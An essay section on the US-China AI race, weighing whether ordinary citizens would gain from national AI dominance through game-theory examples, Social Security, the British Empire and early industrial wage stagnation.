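Taxpayers might have to pay for much of a country's effort to win the AI race. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. Each trillion would cost about $2,900 per American, nearly three times what Senator Sanders's proposed fund would pay a person in a year.

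It isn't clear that China is running the same race. Transformer points out that China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through industry, and that the government hasn't tried to pool the country's computing power. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of treating its beliefs about the rivalry as doctrine. But Aschenbrenner forecast that the Party would make an all-out effort once it saw how powerful AI had become, so its present plans don't refute him.

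Even if America won the AI race completely, most Americans could miss out on the gains. Amodei worries that Silicon Valley might become a separate economy that grows at a different speed from everywhere else. That growth would appear in official American statistics, but a cleaner in Ohio would share in it as little as a cleaner in Seoul.

### Why leaders might race when citizens would rather not

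Katzke and Futerman accept that a government might race even if it knew the danger. Suppose American officials think they would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they built one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they care only about their country's survival, and consider a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control of their own, they will build one.

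But if both countries could hold back, Katzke and Futerman think both would prefer to. In their example, each country gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the other country holds back, then

Value of holding back = 10p

Value of racing = 2p + (1−p) = p + 1

Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. A little trust would therefore be enough, and inspections could provide it.

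The answer depends heavily on how much winning is worth. If a country that raced alone got 9 instead of 2, it would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. If it got more than 10, it would always do better by racing. Aschenbrenner seems to see the situation this way, since he calls hopes for a safety treaty fanciful. Tegmark argues instead, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, that a coalition trying to win the race would damage America's own security.

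People in the same country may also value winning very differently. A president who would control the AI, or a founder whose shares would soar, might value winning at 12, while a shop worker who would receive a small payment and face the same risk of war might value it at 2. The leaders would then race even though most of their citizens would rather hold back, and the same could happen in the rival country. Voters could correct this only if they knew what was happening, which a secret project would prevent.

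### American or Chinese leadership

A citizen of neither China nor the United States began the online discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* by asking what life would be like for non-citizens under each government. Someone replied that the choice is rarely between the two. If China would get AGI soon after the United States anyway, American policy may decide only whether that happens three months later or twelve.

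Chinese citizens may have the most to fear from their own government's success. Amodei thinks they are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression, and they have no say in what their government does. It already uses AI to watch people, including the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. But an American victory wouldn't necessarily free them. Under the deal Aschenbrenner proposes, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs, so the Chinese Communist Party could remain in power whichever country won.

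Some people in the online discussion expect the Chinese Communist Party to share AI wealth more equally than American politicians would. About 800 million people in China have escaped extreme poverty since the late 1970s, although they couldn't vote their leaders out. The government has also publicised court rulings that protect workers whom companies want to replace with AI. But another participant notes that President Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism". Chinese citizenship doesn't guarantee an equal share even now. Rural pensions average little more than 200 yuan a month, about $30, while retired urban employees typically get more than 3,000 yuan.

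Americans have more ways than Chinese citizens to change their government's policies. Participants who favour American leadership cite the courts, the free press and elections, and one thinks voters could move the United States towards a basic income within a few years if AI took their jobs. Chinese workers would have to wait for the Party to decide on such a policy.

For people in other countries, which winner would be better depends largely on where they live. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* argues that a government can be autocratic at home without threatening anyone abroad, so foreigners should ask how aggressive it is. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, whereas the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and went to war with Iran in 2026. But China claims Taiwan and refuses to rule out taking it by force, so people there have good reason to want an American lead, though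 Iranians may not.

A Nigerian is less likely to face either army and may care more about access to AI. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese. Amodei's coalition would share the benefits of AI with poorer countries that joined, but whether Nigerians received them would depend on their government's decision to join.

### Whether winners would favour their compatriots

The winners might look after fellow citizens even if they no longer needed them. Americans already favour one another. Only about 6% of charitable donations in the United States go to international causes, although the money would usually buy far more in a poor country. Foreign aid was around 1% of the federal budget even before the government closed its main aid agency in 2025, while Social Security, the public pension system, takes more than a fifth.

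If the people who controlled the AI kept these giving habits, a poor American could expect more from them than a poor Kenyan could. But the donations are weaker evidence of national loyalty than they seem. Many people give to their own church or university, so they may be more loyal to people they know than to the country as a whole. A founder in San Francisco could feel closer to colleagues in London than to a stranger in Ohio.

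Existing institutions may be more dependable than feelings. Social Security already pays about 70 million people, and to stop the payments, a government would have to repeal the program openly. But it has a serious gap because its pensions depend on past wages. A 60-year-old who lost a job to AI would still get a pension, while a 20-year-old who never found work would get almost none.

### Who gained from the British Empire

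The British Empire is one test of whether national dominance benefits ordinary people. By 1913 Britain ruled almost a quarter of the world's population. In *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire*, Davis and Huttenback (1987) used the accounts of 482 companies, shareholder lists and government budgets to work out who gained from the empire between 1860 and 1912. Until about 1880, companies operating in the empire earned more than those at home, but afterwards they generally earned less.

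Rich investors, especially in and around London, profited from the British Empire, while middle-class taxpayers paid much of the cost of defending it. Davis and Huttenback concluded that the empire moved income from the middle class to the upper class and that Britons as a whole gained nothing. Settlers in Canada and Australia did better, because taxpayers in Britain paid for most of their defence. *Imperial Measurement* (Niemietz, 2024) also finds that colonial powers spent more on their armed forces than their less imperialist neighbours and had higher taxes as a result.

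Other economic historians reply that Britain's defence costs compared well with those of France and Germany, and that company accounts are a poor guide to what investors earned. Michael Edelstein's higher estimates suggest that by 1913 the empire made Britain's national income around 5% or 6% higher than it would have been if the colonies had been independent and less open to trade.

Even a gain of that size might have brought most people very little. If it had been 5% of national income and had gone to Britons in proportion to their wealth, the richest 1% would have received about 3.3% of national income, because they owned roughly two-thirds of all personal wealth. The poorest 90% owned less than a tenth of the wealth, so they would have shared under 0.5% of national income. Workers also benefited from cheap food and jobs in export industries, though trade could have provided some of this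 without an empire.

Most Indians were British subjects too, but they benefited little from it. Daunton (2023) describes the argument, made famous by the Indian politician Dadabhai Naoroji, that British rule drained India of wealth and expertise. Naoroji calculated that Indians paid twice as large a share of their income in tax as the English did. A London constituency elected him to the House of Commons in 1892, but nobody living in India could vote in elections to the House. Where people lived, their race and their rank mattered more than their shared nationality.

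The British case is good evidence that a country can dominate others without enriching most of its own people. It is much weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner and Amodei, because they worry most about the consequences of defeat. The navy that guarded the empire also helped protect Britain from invasion, and company accounts don't measure what that protection was worth to ordinary people.

### When British wages lagged behind output

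Early industrial Britain is a test of how long workers in a leading economy might wait for their share of its growth. The economic historian Robert Allen found that real wages (wages adjusted for prices) lagged behind output per worker. He called this lag "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory towns in the 1840s.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wages | Labour share, if it was 60% in 1780 |
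|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | Up 46% | Up 12% | Falls to 46% |
| 1840–1900 | Up 90% | Up 123% | Recovers to 54% |

The last column is a rough calculation from Allen's growth figures, because wages and output aren't adjusted for exactly the same prices. In his account, new machinery at first made capital scarce and profitable. Owners reinvested their profits, and once they had built enough factories, wages began to rise quickly.

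Economic historians disagree about how long and how severe the pause was. In 1983, Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that manual workers' real wages had nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein later found a much smaller rise, and Allen uses his figures. Gregory Clark, using a different price index, finds faster growth than Feinstein. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf found that the incomes of men hired by the year instead of by the day kept closer to output, partly because people were working more days. Besides machines, long wars with France, taxes on imported grain, and a rough doubling of Britain's population also held wages down.

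If Allen is right, a British man who started work in 1780 probably died before wages caught up. He still earned more than most labourers elsewhere in Europe, because British wages were already high. A labourer's country was therefore a good predictor of his wages, but mill ownership better predicted who received the gains from growth.

Britain's wage stagnation ended while factory owners still needed people to run their machines, and many working men gained the vote in 1867 and 1884. Workers in a leading AI country could face a similar wait for higher wages if companies still needed them. Under full automation, however, building more factories would not create the demand for labour that raised wages in Britain.
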